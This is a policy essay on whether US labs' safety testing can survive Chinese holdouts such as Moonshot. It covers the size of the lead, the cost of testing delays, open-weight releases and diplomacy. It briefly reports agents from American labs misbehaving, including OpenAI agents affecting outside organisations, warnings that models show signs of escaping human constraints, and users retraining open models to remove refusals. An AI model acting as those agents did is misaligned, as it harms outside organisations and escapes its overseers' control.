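A US law could keep a dangerous foreign model off the American market, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from training one in Beijing. SAFA would have no power over a company that never joined. If only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic follow a common standard, it protects people from a dangerous capability only until somebody else releases the same capability without safeguards. The longer the three companies wait before each release, the more time outsiders have to catch up. This is the holdout problem, and how serious it is depends mostly on how far behind the outsiders are.

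### The size of the lead

People disagreed most about the lead in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model did better on benchmarks than in practice. He put it at least four months behind, and his best guess was six.

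Later estimates of the lead are mostly close to six months. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave that figure in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November the writer Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, applied the same index to Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on October 23, six months after a US model first passed its score.

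These estimates compare released models. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for a time, so the labs' lead may be longer if unreleased models are counted.

### A six-month lead and a six-week test

Suppose US companies are 26 weeks ahead, and each new model undergoes six weeks of testing before release. The table shows how many weeks of that lead remain under three assumptions.

| Models tested so far | Research continues during the tests | Work on the next model waits for the tests | Work waits, and outsiders lose three weeks each time |
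|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| 5 | 20 | −4 | 11 |

If research continues during the test, the companies lose six weeks only once, because every later release moves back by the same amount. If work on the next model has to wait for the test to end, they lose another six weeks each time, and the outsiders are ahead by the fifth model. If the companies' lead is four months, the lowest in Epoch AI's range, the outsiders would catch up by the third. If Fedasiuk was right in July, they would have caught up after the first test.

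The last column allows for outsiders who depend on the leaders. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down. Some Chinese capabilities are homegrown, but others come from smuggled chips, espionage and distillation from US models. A company that copies a US model through its public version can't start until the release, so a late release also delays the copy. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee had good reason to stress this, since it was arguing for tougher action against China. Nobody knows whether outsiders would lose half as much time as the leaders.

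A release standard would work much like the first column, and a limit on the pace of research more like the second. Anthropic's recent delay shows the difference. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the group's model, starting pretraining six weeks late postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Such a delay barely reduces the lead, but it also gains very little time.

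Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor would do more. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If Chinese companies did not also slow down, the second delay would use up most of a six-month lead. Both delays are median results from a very uncertain forecasting model.

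### Open-weight models

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on July 16 and posted its weights on July 27, after which it could no longer withdraw the model. If someone finds a dangerous use for it, the company can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch. It also can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers or stop them from training it not to refuse requests.

A weaker model that helps any attacker can do more damage than a stronger one that mostly refuses. The British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. But Kimi K3 did not refuse much to begin with, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

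A common standard could apply to open-weight models, but testing would have to happen before the weights are public, and the developer should get no credit for safeguards that users can remove. Testers would retrain the model to be harmful and judge the result. Kimi K3's release suggests a practical way to make time for these tests. For 11 days, people could use the model only through services that Moonshot could still change or shut off, and the two institutes wrote their assessment before the weights came out. A standard could require such a period, probably a longer one, and hold back the weights if testers found a serious problem.

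SAFA's planners do not expect to cover Meta or many open-weight developers at first, according to 李. That is reasonable if those developers' models are below the threshold, but they may not stay below it for long. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. If SAFA launches early in 2027 and the gap stays the same, open-weight models could by that summer match the best closed models available at launch.

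Open-weight developers reply, as Zuckerberg and Cohere's Aidan Gomez have, that common rules would put too much power in a few companies. They have a point about customers' dependence on providers. Fable 5's users lost access overnight in June, but a customer that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using it whatever a company or government decides.

They can also cite the House committee's findings. Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track, and the committee found no American alternative at the same price and performance. A rule that slowed only American open-weight developers would push more customers towards Chinese models. Hassabis's plan avoids this in principle because foreign developers would have to pass the same tests to sell in the US, but that requirement would be much harder to enforce for a model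 anyone can download than for a paid service.

### Amodei's dilemma over China

Amodei wants to slow down but also wants the US to stay ahead of China. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the US were two years ahead, it might spend six months, a quarter of its lead, on making its models safe. If the two countries were evenly matched, he said, the US would have to fear both an unsafe Chinese model and Chinese domination, "a very bad dilemma where there are no options". A quarter of today's six-month lead would be about six and a half weeks, close to the delay Anthropic announced in November.

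In 2026, Amodei argued that the US and other democracies should coordinate with China as far as they can verify that it complies, and that the US should keep its export controls. In the September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. In November, he called a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A week later, he said he would support a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He evidently doesn't expect China to agree to such a pause soon.

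*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". It also describes the reactions of Chinese researchers quoted in the state-run *Global Times*. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

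Xiang is right that export controls give China a reason to refuse a deal, though they also preserve the lead that lets US companies take time over safety. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second, and that the US should be ready to threaten to slow China down to get a mutual slowdown. Lifland would have the US pause its own research first, to show China it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely could if negotiations failed. Amodei's approach risks less if talks fail, but it offers China little in return for slowing down. A deal lasting years would probably have to include some relief from export controls, tied to inspections.

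Washington has not settled on a direction. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that since November 19 the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

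### What Beijing and Chinese companies say about the risks

Chinese officials have acknowledged the dangers. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. On November 3 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to 凤凰网. Neither statement commits Chinese companies to wait for anyone else's tests.

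Chinese companies have made promises similar to those of their American rivals. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework by the end of 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments that covered adversarial testing and data security. Common test methods therefore seem a more promising subject for talks than a common limit on the pace of AI development.

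The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun with smaller measures. Before their September dialogue on AI, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to agree on the most urgent safety concerns and share research. During Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei praised this in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not delay a release, and each side would still decide what to report.

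### International statements

Twenty-one countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on September 22, as Stan reported. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. The countries' joint statement doesn't oblige any company to test a model or hold one back. Governments would first have to write the oversight into law or a treaty.

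Britain wants to go further in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China. The Prime Minister's Office says Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks come closest to a release standard, but the outline gives nobody the power to block a model that fails them. Burnham has also suggested that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the compact might delay binding rules in Britain.

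### Whether restraint by a few is worth it

Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks saw Kimi K3 as evidence that the US could lose the AI race and should regulate as little as possible. The argument is that if outsiders will soon release a similar model anyway, a delay costs American companies sales without protecting anyone for long.

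This argument is most persuasive for misuse. A criminal can wait six months for an open model that doesn't refuse. But the delay helps if defenders get the capability first. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos, for that purpose. Every flaw its members repair before an outsider has a comparable model is one fewer for attackers to use.

The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because the leaders themselves build the most capable models. American labs' agents caused the worst known incidents of 2026. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, including cases involving Australian government websites. OpenAI could have prevented those incidents by being more careful, whatever Moonshot did.

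Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, also thinks the US has room to slow its research because its main advantage is in computing power, where it leads China by about nine to one (Wang's figure is seven). Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. If China put half its computing power into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much left for running AI. Parrack adds that careful work may add little time overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

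One objection to Parrack's case is that a lab working 1.9 times as fast should be pulling away, yet the gap in Epoch AI's index has averaged only seven months since 2023. The gap is probably this small because Chinese companies can copy methods that others have shown to work. They would lose that help once they drew level, so catching up with a paused American lab should be easier than overtaking it. Parrack's case still depends on the export controls holding and on labs protecting their weights from theft.

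In the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands accepts that the US can slow down but wants it to secure Chinese restraint in return. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the US has. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a long American pause but weak against a few weeks of tests before each release.

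The companies could write the standard to account for a shrinking lead. They might always require the tests but shorten any waiting period on research if the lead fell below three months. An outside party would have to measure the lead, because each company would gain from exaggerating China's progress. CAISI already does such measurements, and in April it put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
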